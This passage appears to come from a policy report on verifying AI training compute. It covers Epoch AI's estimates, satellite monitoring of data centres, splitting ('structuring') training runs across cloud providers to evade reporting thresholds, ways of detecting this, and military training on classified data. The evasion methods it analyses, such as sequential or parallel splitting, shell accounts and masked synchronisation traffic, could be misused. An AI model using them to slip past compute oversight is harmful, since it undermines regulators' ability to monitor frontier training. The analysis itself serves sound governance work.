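All these scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. Some developers may have become more open since then, though the new American laws don't require them to publish training compute.

### How outsiders estimate a run

Epoch AI maintains the best-known public estimates. The hardware formula usually requires a guess at utilisation, so when a developer has published enough for both formulas, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the parameters and the data. It used this method to estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

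When Epoch AI has to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores, it takes other models whose compute is known and fits a curve relating compute to performance on a particular test. It then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the model's score. It repeats this for several tests and takes the median of the results.

To test this method, Epoch AI applied it to models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the curve in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of between 1.1 and 5 in 90% of cases. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

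The method works badly for newer models. Algorithms keep improving, so a curve based on older models overestimates the training compute of newer ones. Epoch AI also doesn't use test scores to estimate training compute for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, whose scores partly reflect the extra computation they do when they answer.

In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it believed had taken more than 10^25 FLOP. Some examples show how much the evidence varies:

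| Model | Estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Training time, available chips, and statements by xAI and Elon Musk |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP | Comparison with earlier and rival models |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP | Anthropic's remarks about the cost |
| o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Above 10^25 FLOP, no figure | Performance and the developer's resources |

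Whether these estimates are good enough depends on the threshold. If the GPT-4.5 estimate were five times too high, the true figure would still be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. But the estimate is below California's threshold, and if it were too low by only the average factor of 2.2, the true figure would be 1.4 × 10^26, above that threshold. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, includes California's threshold. Of the models in the table, only Grok 3 was clearly above it, and xAI's public statements helped to establish that.

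It is unclear whether anyone has published a compute estimate for a closed frontier model released in 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A larger estimate for a 2026 model should have replaced it, but the summary may have been out of date, since its figures on chip ownership stopped at the end of 2025. A smaller or more speculative estimate could also exist without appearing there. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. If that is roughly right, most of their developers will have published too little for anyone to estimate the training compute well.

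### Data centres seen from above

Large data centres are much harder to hide than training runs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers identify these data centres in satellite images, mainly by their rows of backup generators, electrical substations, and cooling equipment on or around the buildings. The researchers can also tell when each building went up by comparing images over time.

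A data center's cooling equipment gives an idea of the computing power inside, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units, measures their fans, and looks up how much heat equipment of that size can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, it counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A calculation from the water flow stated in a permit gave almost exactly the same number.

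From there, Epoch AI works out the power available for computing and divides it by the power each chip needs. It often has to guess the type of chip from what the owner had recently bought. About 80% of its estimates of computing power supply should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

In a larger mistake, Epoch AI confused one kind of cooling equipment with another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, but each can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

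As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database is most likely to miss sites below 100 MW, which could still host a large training run. The 32,500 H100s in the earlier example would need only about 46 MW.

### Filings that anyone can read

Local permits are the most useful official documents for checking satellite images. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their backup generators burn diesel, and gas turbines need one too. Many local governments put these permits online. A permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name.

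Developers often install enough backup generators to run the whole site, but some of the largest new data centres have much less backup power. A generator permit can therefore understate a site's capacity. It can also overstate capacity if the company never completes the project. For similar reasons, the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check.

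A tax agreement between a county and a developer may describe a planned site, and grid operators sometimes announce large new connections. Listed companies' accounts give their total capital spending, but don't show how much goes to training. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW per building for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, after combining six sources that gave between 139 and 190 MW.

None of these filings gives the compute used in a training run. Among the public documents about AI models themselves, the European Commission's list names models without their compute, and California's model reports can leave it out. Published military contracts are even less direct evidence of compute, since they show what an office agreed to pay a cloud provider.

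### What a 100-megawatt site could do

Even without a developer's figures, the power supply of a site puts a limit on the training that can happen there. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in the building:

700 × 1.82 × 1.08 ≈ 1,400 watts, or 1.4 kilowatts

A site with 100 MW, or 100,000 kilowatts, can therefore run about 71,000 H100s. By the hardware formula, the most they could do in 90 days at 40% utilisation is

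71,000 × 7,776,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That would be enough for two runs at California's threshold. The limit changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Change in assumption | H100s | Most compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| More power needed for networking and peak cooling | 57,000 | 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP |
| True capacity 1.4 times the estimate | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
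| 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 71,000 | 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The second row uses the allowances in Epoch AI's data-centre model for companies such as Google and Amazon. The last row may be the most realistic, because Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers. Newer chips do more computation per watt, which would raise the limit again.

The calculation is most useful for showing that a run was too large for a particular site. A 10 MW site full of H100s could perform only 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation, even with 8-bit numbers, so a 10^26 FLOP run completed in that time must have taken place at least partly elsewhere. The calculation can't show that a run took place at the 100 MW site, because companies may use the data centres Epoch AI tracks for experiments, for training, or for serving finished models to customers, as Epoch AI notes.

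An outsider may not know whose models a data center is running. AI developers rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says that the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. Epoch AI has instead tried to estimate how much computing each developer uses in total. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers, including OpenAI and Google. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share at 10–15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. These totals combine research, training and inference, so a sudden increase could mean that OpenAI was training a larger model or that ChatGPT had gained users.

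A figure for the energy used in training would be more informative than a site's capacity, and a carbon figure can serve as a rough substitute. Meta reported emissions of 1,999 tons for training Llama 4, before counting its purchases of clean energy. If the power grid emitted 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, an assumption made only for illustration, Meta used about 5 million kilowatt-hours. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that comes to between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, depending on whether Meta counted the whole data centre or only the chips. Ten of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published no environmental figures that would allow such an estimate.

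### Why developers keep the figures private

Wan and colleagues suspect that competition is the main reason. Companies have invested enormous sums in computing and may see it as one of their main advantages over rivals. Copyright lawsuits also discourage them from discussing their training data. If a developer won't say how much data it used, outsiders lack one of the two numbers in the simplest formula for estimating training compute.

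The competitive argument for keeping training compute secret is fairly strong for a run that hasn't finished, since the figure would alert rivals to the next model. It is weaker once the model is on sale, because well-funded rivals can then test the model themselves and buy the same satellite images as Epoch AI. At that point, secrecy may keep more from the public than from competitors. A total for a finished run could still help rivals judge how efficient the developer's methods were, especially if they also know the number of parameters.

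IBM and Writer published their figures without obvious harm. Wan and colleagues conclude from such differences between companies that openness depends largely on a company's own choices and that market conditions don't prevent it. That is persuasive for companies like IBM and Writer, but much less so for OpenAI or Anthropic, which have more to lose because rivals are more eager to copy them. xAI is better evidence for their conclusion, because it competes at the frontier and Musk has posted publicly about its largest data centres.

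Security is the other common justification. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and Google have used it to explain some of their refusals, though not necessarily those about compute. Yet both companies publish some of their measures against model theft, which seem at least as sensitive as compute figures. The number of operations in a finished run would hardly help a thief, but the location and layout of a cluster might, so the case for withholding those is stronger.

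Some companies may see no benefit in publishing. One that declined to take part in the Transparency Index said its staff were too busy. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, received scores, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The researchers don't expect market forces to make developers more open about compute.

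A developer could answer most of the objections by waiting until a model's release to publish its training compute to within a factor of two. That figure would reveal little about the developer's methods but would still be more precise than most outside estimates of closed models.

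## Training runs divided among several contractors

If a developer rents from six cloud companies, each company has an accurate record of only part of the developer's work. This can make a reporting requirement for providers ineffective, whether or not the developer intended that.

### Ordinary reasons for using several providers

Developers often add a provider because they can't get enough chips from the ones they have. Anthropic planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 but was heading for eightyfold, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. In May it agreed to take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. In August it signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*). Its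 compute deals over 11 months came to $517 billion, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Anthropic's hosts therefore now go well beyond Amazon and Google, the two documented in 2024. Neither SpaceXAI nor Volta is a prime contractor on JWCC.

Anthropic rented Colossus 1 for inference, to raise usage limits for its subscribers. But if the site's chips were all H100s, they could perform about 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run on its list in September. A site that a developer rents to answer chatbot queries may therefore be large enough to train a frontier model, and the developer could switch it to training without signing a new contract.

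Electricity is another reason to divide work. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* puts the power demand of the largest runs well above 100 MW and notes that developers struggle to get that much in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. If one provider runs all the sites, it holds all the records, and Heim and colleagues think it could recognise a divided run fairly easily. Recognising one is much harder when the sites belong to competing companies.

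Developers may also send different stages of the work to different hosts. Anthropic trains its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic partners with Google and Broadcom for 3.5GW AI compute expansion* (2026) reports that this lets the company match each task, such as large-scale training or fine-tuning, to the chips that do it most efficiently. Amazon remains its primary training partner (ITPro, *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*). A list of suppliers doesn't show which of them hosted each stage of a particular model's training.

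Such a division can hide a reportable total by accident. Take the earlier model that came to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP under the European way of counting, and suppose its developer used a different provider for each stage:

| Provider | Work | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pre-training | 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| C | Writing synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

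No provider supplied 10^26 FLOP. Provider C would see only inference, and might reasonably assume that its customer was running a chatbot.

### Dividing a run to avoid a report

Deliberately dividing a training run to avoid reports is called structuring, a term from banking, where some customers split up transactions for the same reason. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, describe two ways to do this. A developer can train the model in stages, moving it partly trained from one account or provider to the next, or train a copy at each provider at the same time, with regular exchanges to keep the copies in step. They also use the term for disguising the work, which workload classification tries to detect.

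Seferis and Fist consider the sequential version the simplest and cheapest, since the training hardly changes. The parallel version is harder because the providers' data centres must exchange data over long distances.

A provider can't tell from its own records whether a developer split a training run to avoid a report or for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's deals with several providers make obvious commercial sense, and there is no sign that it made them to avoid reporting. A regulator that treated using several providers as suspicious in itself would suspect most of the industry. It would do better to add up the parts in every case and ask about motives only if the developer failed to report the total.

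### Six providers and 5 × 10^26 FLOP

Suppose a law required cloud providers to report any customer that used more than 10^26 FLOP for training. No federal law in force does this for American customers, so the trigger is hypothetical. A developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, and shares the work equally among six providers:

(5 × 10^26) ÷ 6 ≈ 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP

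Each provider's share of the training run is below the reporting threshold, so none of the six providers has to report, although the whole run uses five times the threshold. Using H100s at 40% utilisation, each provider would supply about 27,000 chips for 90 days and bill for 58.5 million chip-hours.

The result depends on how the law requires providers to count FLOP. At peak speed, 58.5 million chip-hours come to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If providers had to assume peak speed, all six would report this customer. But they would also report customers that, at 40% utilisation, had used only 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

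Dividing a training run among several providers makes the providers' reports ineffective, but it doesn't change the developer's own duties. The European Union, California and New York base those duties on the model's total training compute, regardless of how many companies supplied the chips. An honest developer would therefore count the full 5 × 10^26 FLOP and comply.

Dividing a run among several providers makes a dishonest declaration harder to disprove. If a developer used six providers but declared only one, along with the 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP it ran there, that provider's invoice would match the declaration. Checking billing records works well when a developer has a single host, but here it would appear to confirm the false declaration unless the inspector knew that five other invoices existed.

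### How many providers a developer would need

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that a developer would need more than ten providers to split a frontier run into shares below the threshold. They assumed that each new generation of models needs about ten times the compute of the last, and that legislators set the threshold slightly above the compute used to train existing models. A next-generation run would then use about ten times the threshold, so its developer would have to divide it into at least 11 equal shares to keep each one below it. They thought it would be very hard to find that many capable providers, and even harder to use them all without being noticed.

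The number changes with the size of the model and with the threshold:

| Training compute of the model | Providers needed to stay below 10^26 FLOP each | To stay below 10^25 FLOP each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 | 21 |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 6 | 51 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 11 | 101 |

The estimate holds for a developer that wants to leap a full generation ahead of the threshold, but it is much less reassuring for one that wants a model at only two or five times the threshold. Better algorithms also reduce the number of providers needed over time. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. On that trend, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10^26 next year and 1.1 × 10^26 the year after, and the number of providers would drop from 11 to four and then to two. By then the model would no longer be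 at the frontier, but that matters only if the law aims at the newest abilities rather than dangerous ones.

The number of providers may also be growing. Both papers' arguments depend on few companies being able to host frontier training, and Seferis and Fist assume fewer than ten. But a provider that hosts a sixth of a run doesn't need enough chips for all of it, and the Volta deal suggests that a new company can win a very large customer almost immediately. Heim and colleagues' argument was strong when they made it, but it now needs an updated count of providers, which nobody seems to have published.

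### The method proposed by Seferis and Fist

Seferis and Fist argue that providers could detect structuring with data they already mostly have: the customer's identity, the machines and hours billed, the speed of the links between machines, and the traffic in and out of the cluster. Providers would also ask the customer what each job is for.

The provider would then classify each job. If the customer says a job is training, the provider would accept that. Otherwise it would compare the job's total compute, computing speed and connection speed with a limit for each. A job above all three limits would count as training, and a job above only one or two would count as potential training. A job below all three would be cleared.

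The limit on total compute has to be far below the legal threshold, because several small jobs may help train one model. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24. At 40% utilisation that is about 700,000 H100-hours, or $2.1 million at the $3 hourly price assumed earlier. Many customers besides the few frontier developers spend that much.

The next step groups one customer's jobs, including those at other providers. A program adds up potential training jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. It also tries combinations of the two. If the combined total or speed is too high, the customer goes on a list for inspection.

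To detect a divided run, the providers would have to pool their figures, either with each other or through a central body, using the same identifier for the same customer. In the six-provider example, the pooled total would be 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and even two of the six shares would add up to 1.7 × 10^26. A central body could discover that the run exceeded the threshold without figures from every provider, though it would underestimate the total compute.

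The speed test may make pooling unnecessary in this case. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so low that a developer who stayed below it would need three to four years to train a frontier model, by which time the model would be obsolete. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, this gives

10^26 ÷ (3 × 365 × 86,400) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second

or about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. Each of the six providers in the example supplies ten times as many, so each could flag the customer on its own. Pooling is needed for cases in which every share is small or slow enough to pass the speed test too.

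### How convincing the case is

A limit equivalent to 2,700 H100s would catch many uses besides training. Colossus 1 has about 80 times as many chips, and Anthropic rented it to serve subscribers. Under this method, every popular AI service would be on the inspection list permanently. Seferis and Fist would rather inspect too often than miss a run, and they accept false alarms because so few companies can afford frontier training. That was more reasonable when the largest clusters were used mostly for training. If inspectors expect every large AI company to be on the list, they learn little from finding one there and still have to work out which of its jobs were training.

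*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that the method therefore depends on good workload classification. Seferis and Fist have a partial answer. A customer can disguise its work by adding fake activity, but it can't remove the computation that the training needs, so a large run will always exceed the limits on total compute and speed. They are right, so a disguised run would probably still reach the inspection list, but this doesn't help the inspector tell it apart from the many innocent jobs on the list.

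Seferis and Fist also evaluated their method only by reasoning through scenarios, and concluded that it would work in nearly all of them. They used no provider's data and didn't measure a false-alarm rate. They chose example limits for some quantities and left others for providers and legislators to set. They make a good case that providers could collect the necessary data. But their reasoning can't establish how often the method would be wrong, so a regulator would want a trial with real customers before relying on it.

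The program's weakest point is probably identifying customers. It adds up jobs by customer identifier, so if six shell companies each rent one share of a training run, it counts six customers. Heim and colleagues wrote that reliably linking cloud accounts to real people and companies still needed work, and that AI tools had begun to produce convincing fake identity documents. Every provider would have to check identities to the same standard.

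### Training that synchronises rarely

When a developer trains copies of a model in several places at once, the copies ordinarily exchange updates after every training step. For a frontier model, each exchange moves an amount of data comparable to the size of the whole model, so traffic between two providers would be a useful clue that a training run is split between them.

Newer training methods let each copy work alone for longer before exchanging results. INTELLECT-1, the model trained over the internet, synchronised once every 38 minutes. Over 90 days that would be about 3,400 exchanges, compared with several million if the copies synchronised every second or two. This leaves less traffic to notice, and the long quiet periods make it look more like the traffic of an ordinary company that sometimes moves large files.

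Seferis and Fist still expect such traffic to stand out. They cite experiments that reduced communication by a factor of about 500, and calculate that even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be very large for a frontier model. Exchanges at regular intervals also form a pattern, and a training run normally has little reason to communicate with the outside world. Their method fails only if training needs almost no communication, for instance if a developer could train the parts of a model separately and join them at the end.

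*Distributed and Decentralised Training* is less confident. It describes parallel structuring as much more feasible than before and says developers could probably mask the communication patterns. Monitoring how much data is sent, and to which addresses, might still reveal a divided run, but this would be difficult unless providers shared information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if these methods keep improving, large training runs could become hard to detect physically within a decade.

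The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite used four servers with eight chips each, and INTELLECT-1 had about 10 billion parameters. As of 2025, models trained this way had also scored worse than others of similar size, though their developers were mainly trying to prove that the approach worked. It is therefore unclear whether a developer could train a frontier model this way without a serious loss of quality. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing compute threshold on hardware below every proposed monitoring limit, but that chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections could together restore oversight.

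Less frequent synchronisation reduces the traffic between providers but not the chip-hours they bill. If anything, the total rises, because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges and some of their work is wasted. A body that added up all of a customer's large jobs, whether or not they exchanged data, would still get the right order of magnitude for the run's chip-hours. But it would also count many unrelated jobs, so it would need to know more about each one.

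### Four ways to put the shares together

A regulator that wants the total has four main options, which differ in who gets to see a developer's business.

| Remedy | What it provides | Antitrust cost | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common customer identifiers | A way to match one customer's accounts at several providers | Low if only an authority can match them | Moderate, since separate records become linkable |
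| Central register | The sum of what all providers supplied | Low if providers can't read each other's entries | High, since one body holds every large customer's usage |
| Aggregation rules | A legal duty to count all shares together | Very low | Very low, unless someone has to check the count |
| Developer attestation | A signed list of providers and the total for each model | Low if it goes to an authority, higher if it goes to the providers | Low, since the developer discloses only its own large runs |

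Most of the other measures depend on common identifiers. A developer's subsidiaries would have to share one identifier or at least be linked to their parent company. Seferis and Fist suggest using codes instead of legal names. Codes that refer to companies would protect individuals fairly well, but frontier developers would still be easy to recognise by size. Heim and colleagues add that any method of removing personal details would have to comply with European data-protection law.

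The identifiers are useful only if somebody compares the records. Seferis and Fist think providers might start exchanging information before any law requires it. This would be the quickest solution but the worst for competition, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the same developers and each would learn how much its rivals had sold to whom. A provider could then see which customers were short of chips and charge them more. Heim and colleagues acknowledge the antitrust problem and propose a secure technical system for the exchange. Cryptographic methods can, in principle, let several companies calculate a total without revealing their individual figures, but someone would still have to receive the total and act on it.

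A central register avoids most of this, because each provider reports to an authority and receives no data in return. If providers reported every customer that used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the example, all six shares would reach the register. The authority would have to convert hours on different chips to a common measure, since a TPU and an H100 do different amounts of computing in an hour. A leak from the register would also expose nearly every frontier developer's expansion plans.

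A lower reporting level makes the register harder to evade but covers more unrelated businesses. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the same trade-off for limits on unmonitored clusters, where a lower limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive. It also mentions asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or giving the job to intelligence agencies. Competent adversaries might be able to get around the internet providers' checks, and either measure would affect far more people than a register of very large cloud customers.

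Aggregation rules are the least burdensome option because they only define what counts. The November export rule's test for linked data centres would not reliably treat those of six unrelated providers as linked. A rule about training runs could instead count all the computation that went into one model, or all the computation one customer used in a given period. Only the developer knows the total for a model. Providers could help calculate a customer's total, but it would include inference. For example, a company that kept 5,400 H100s busy with chatbot queries for 18 months, the longest training time that Seferis and Fist consider realistic, would reach 10^26 FLOP without training anything.

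Attestation fills that gap by making the developer state which jobs belonged to which model. Before renting a very large cluster, the developer would sign a declaration naming the other providers and the expected total. The declaration should go to an authority rather than to the six providers, because each provider could use knowledge of the developer's other suppliers in price negotiations. A dishonest developer could still leave out five of the providers, but the omission would be a clear false statement of fact, which is much easier to prove than a bad estimate of utilisation.

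Inspectors would need a way to test these declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests combining self-reports with inspections and warns that distributed training may force inspectors to monitor fairly small data centres. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record timestamped digital fingerprints of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, without revealing the content. If an inspector later asked, the operator would have to show that its declared work accounted for the recorded traffic, so it would have to explain any undeclared exchanges with another site. The device is only a schematic design so far, and every site an inspector wanted to check would need one.

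For the six-provider example, attestation combined with a central register looks like the best option. The authority can use the developer's list to see which invoices to expect, and the providers' reports to check whether any are missing. Neither requires providers to share data with competitors or anyone to read a customer's files. The reporting level could stay high enough to exclude most customers, because two matching reports would be enough to expose a developer that claimed to be below the threshold.

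The combination works less well across borders. Seferis and Fist expect politics to be the main obstacle to pooling, since the United States, the European Union and China would have to agree on a procedure and a body to run it. A register that covered only American providers would miss any part of a training run carried out in a country that refused to take part. It would also miss any part that the developer ran in its own data centre, unless the law covered data centre owners too.

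## Military training runs and the effect of concentrated contracts

Even a register covering every American cloud provider could miss training on the military's classified networks, where very few outsiders can see the records. In 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train models on classified data. It also buys models and computing from many of the companies that would have to report civilian training, which could make those companies easier to question or harder to police.

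### Training on classified data

The US military already uses commercial models on secret documents. Using a model to answer questions about a document does not change the model, but training it on the document could cause it to retain some of the secret information.

The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* summarises a March 2026 report by MIT Technology Review, which cited a US defence official. The training would take place on a copy of a company's model, in a data centre accredited for classified projects. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff with security clearances would see it only in rare cases. Before using classified data, officials planned to test the models on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. According to beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, the Pentagon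 did not comment, so the account depends on unnamed sources. It is unclear whether any training has begun.

Contract documents support part of this account. In July 2025 the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages about them, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The aim of all four agreements is "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for military problems.

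OpenAI's contract of 27 February 2026, which extended its work to classified networks, has a heading on the refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the government blacked out all the text beneath it. An earlier version defined these models as ones for national security with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon say that version was a draft and they never agreed to the phrase. "Refinement" suggests further training, though it could also mean changing a model's instructions or filters. The documents are good evidence that OpenAI agreed to adapt models for the military, but not that it trained any on classified data.

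Training on military images has a longer history. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a contract worth up to $700 million with the start-up Enabled Intelligence. The company's work includes turning satellite and drone footage into training data for Maven, a military programme that began by identifying people and objects in such footage. The March plan would extend training on military data to language models, which could learn from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

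The best official source on classified AI is *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). It covers only the use of finished models. On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection (a start-up backed by Nvidia), Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The companies will work on networks at impact level 6, which is for secret data, and impact level 7, a term Breaking Defense (2026) calls semi-official.

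The Decoder does not name the data centres that would host classified training. The four JWCC holders are obvious candidates because they already run accredited clouds, but this is an inference. Fortune (2026) reports a case of hosting a finished model, in which Amazon supplied the cloud and the software company Palantir supplied the secure platform under a 2024 deal.

### The likely size of a military run

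Adapting an existing model takes far less compute than building a frontier model from scratch. Suppose the Pentagon fine-tuned a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of classified text, the equivalent of 50 million reports of 1,000 tokens each:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^9) = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s could finish this run in about three and a half days. Renting them at the $3 hourly price assumed earlier would cost about $250,000. The amount of text is invented, but even a run 100 times larger would reach only 12% of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

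The contract values also suggest that the training runs were small. If a company spent the whole $200 million on H100s at that price, it would get about 67 million chip-hours, or 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just short of the same threshold. A company could add its own money, and reinforcement learning can take much more compute than ordinary fine-tuning. Still, the 2025 agreements were much more likely to pay for adapting models than for building a frontier model. Most of this work would therefore fall below compute thresholds even if the law didn't exempt the military. An exemption would matter much more if the Pentagon ordered a frontier-scale model.

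### Who could inspect a classified run

Pentagon officials would have the best access, since the department accredits the data centre and owns the data. The developer would know its model and, if its staff ran the job, how many chips it used and for how many hours. The developer could keep those figures in its ordinary company records only if the Pentagon's classification of them allowed it.

The government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February contract. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, although The Intercept was still waiting for documents on the two companies' classified work. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* quotes OpenAI as saying that its cleared staff stay involved and that the set-up allows independent checks of its limits on surveillance and autonomous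 weapons. Those checks concern how the military uses a model, not how it was trained.

The Pentagon's inspector general can audit technology programmes. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2022 audit of Microsoft's headsets for soldiers, which found that officials had not defined basic measures for testing whether soldiers would find the headsets comfortable. The Pentagon may have more authority to check technical claims than ability to do so. Also in 2022, the Pentagon unit that works with Silicon Valley reviewed the forms on which its contractors described their AI. It found that contractors tended to omit even basic details of how their algorithms worked, and that the department lacked "appropriate personnel or tools" to check. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has since halved the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing.

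If a model could reveal secrets in its training data, the Pentagon would probably classify the model as well, and a civilian inspector without a clearance could not test it.

### National-security exemptions

The EU AI Act deals with military AI in Article 2(3). California's SB 53 has no general military exemption, but two of its clauses could have a similar effect.

| Clause | What it does | Example |
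|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(3), first paragraph | Leaves national security to the member states, even if they give the work to a company | A contractor builds a model for a member state's intelligence service |
| Second paragraph | Excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them | A company sells a targeting system only to armies |
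| Third paragraph | Excludes systems that nobody sells or puts into service in the EU, if people there use the output exclusively for those purposes | A system in Virginia sends intelligence reports to a base in Germany |
| SB 53, redactions | Lets a developer remove details from published documents to protect national security | A model report omits a military version's abilities |
| SB 53, federal contracts | Gives way where the law strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract | A contract forbids the developer to mention the model |

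The second and third paragraphs of Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempt military AI "systems", but the duty to notify the European Commission of a very large training run applies to general-purpose "models". Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds what users need, such as an interface. Read literally, the two paragraphs therefore don't exempt models. A developer that supplied a model only to an army would probably argue that the exemption for the system covers the model inside it, and a regulator might well accept that. The question hardly matters for a US military model that nobody offers in Europe.

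Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. The federal-contract clause could keep more from the public, since a developer might not publish a report at all. But the clause applies only where a contract strictly conflicts with the law, so a developer couldn't rely on it merely because the Pentagon was a customer.

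There are very few federal requirements from which military training runs could be exempt while the FRONTIER Act and similar bills are pending. The main rules on national-security AI came from a 2024 presidential memorandum, NSM-25, which the Trump administration was reconsidering when Toh and Ayoub wrote in March 2026. It requires agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses of AI but does not require them to give it to Congress or the public. Agencies can waive the memorandum's safeguards for a year at a time and renew the waiver indefinitely. The memorandum excludes autonomous weapons, which have their own Pentagon directive.

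### One model with civilian and military customers

The European exemption applies only to AI systems that are exclusively for military purposes. The introduction to the AI Act explains that a system sold for both military and civilian purposes remains covered by the Act. If OpenAI offers a model to European businesses, it still has a duty to notify even if it also sells the model to the Pentagon. Anyone who puts an exempt military system to civilian use, even temporarily, has to make it comply with the Act.

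A developer can serve the civilian and military markets separately by fine-tuning a copy of its civilian model for military use. Suppose it trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, releases it in Europe, and then fine-tunes a copy on classified text with the 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP calculated above. The developer has to notify the Commission of the original, but the copy could be exempt if nobody used it for anything except military purposes. The civilian model's declared compute wouldn't change, because the fine-tuning contributed nothing to that model.

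If the developer used the military copy's outputs to train its next civilian model, the compute spent on generating them would count under the Commission's guidelines, but the Commission could hardly check a figure from a classified network.

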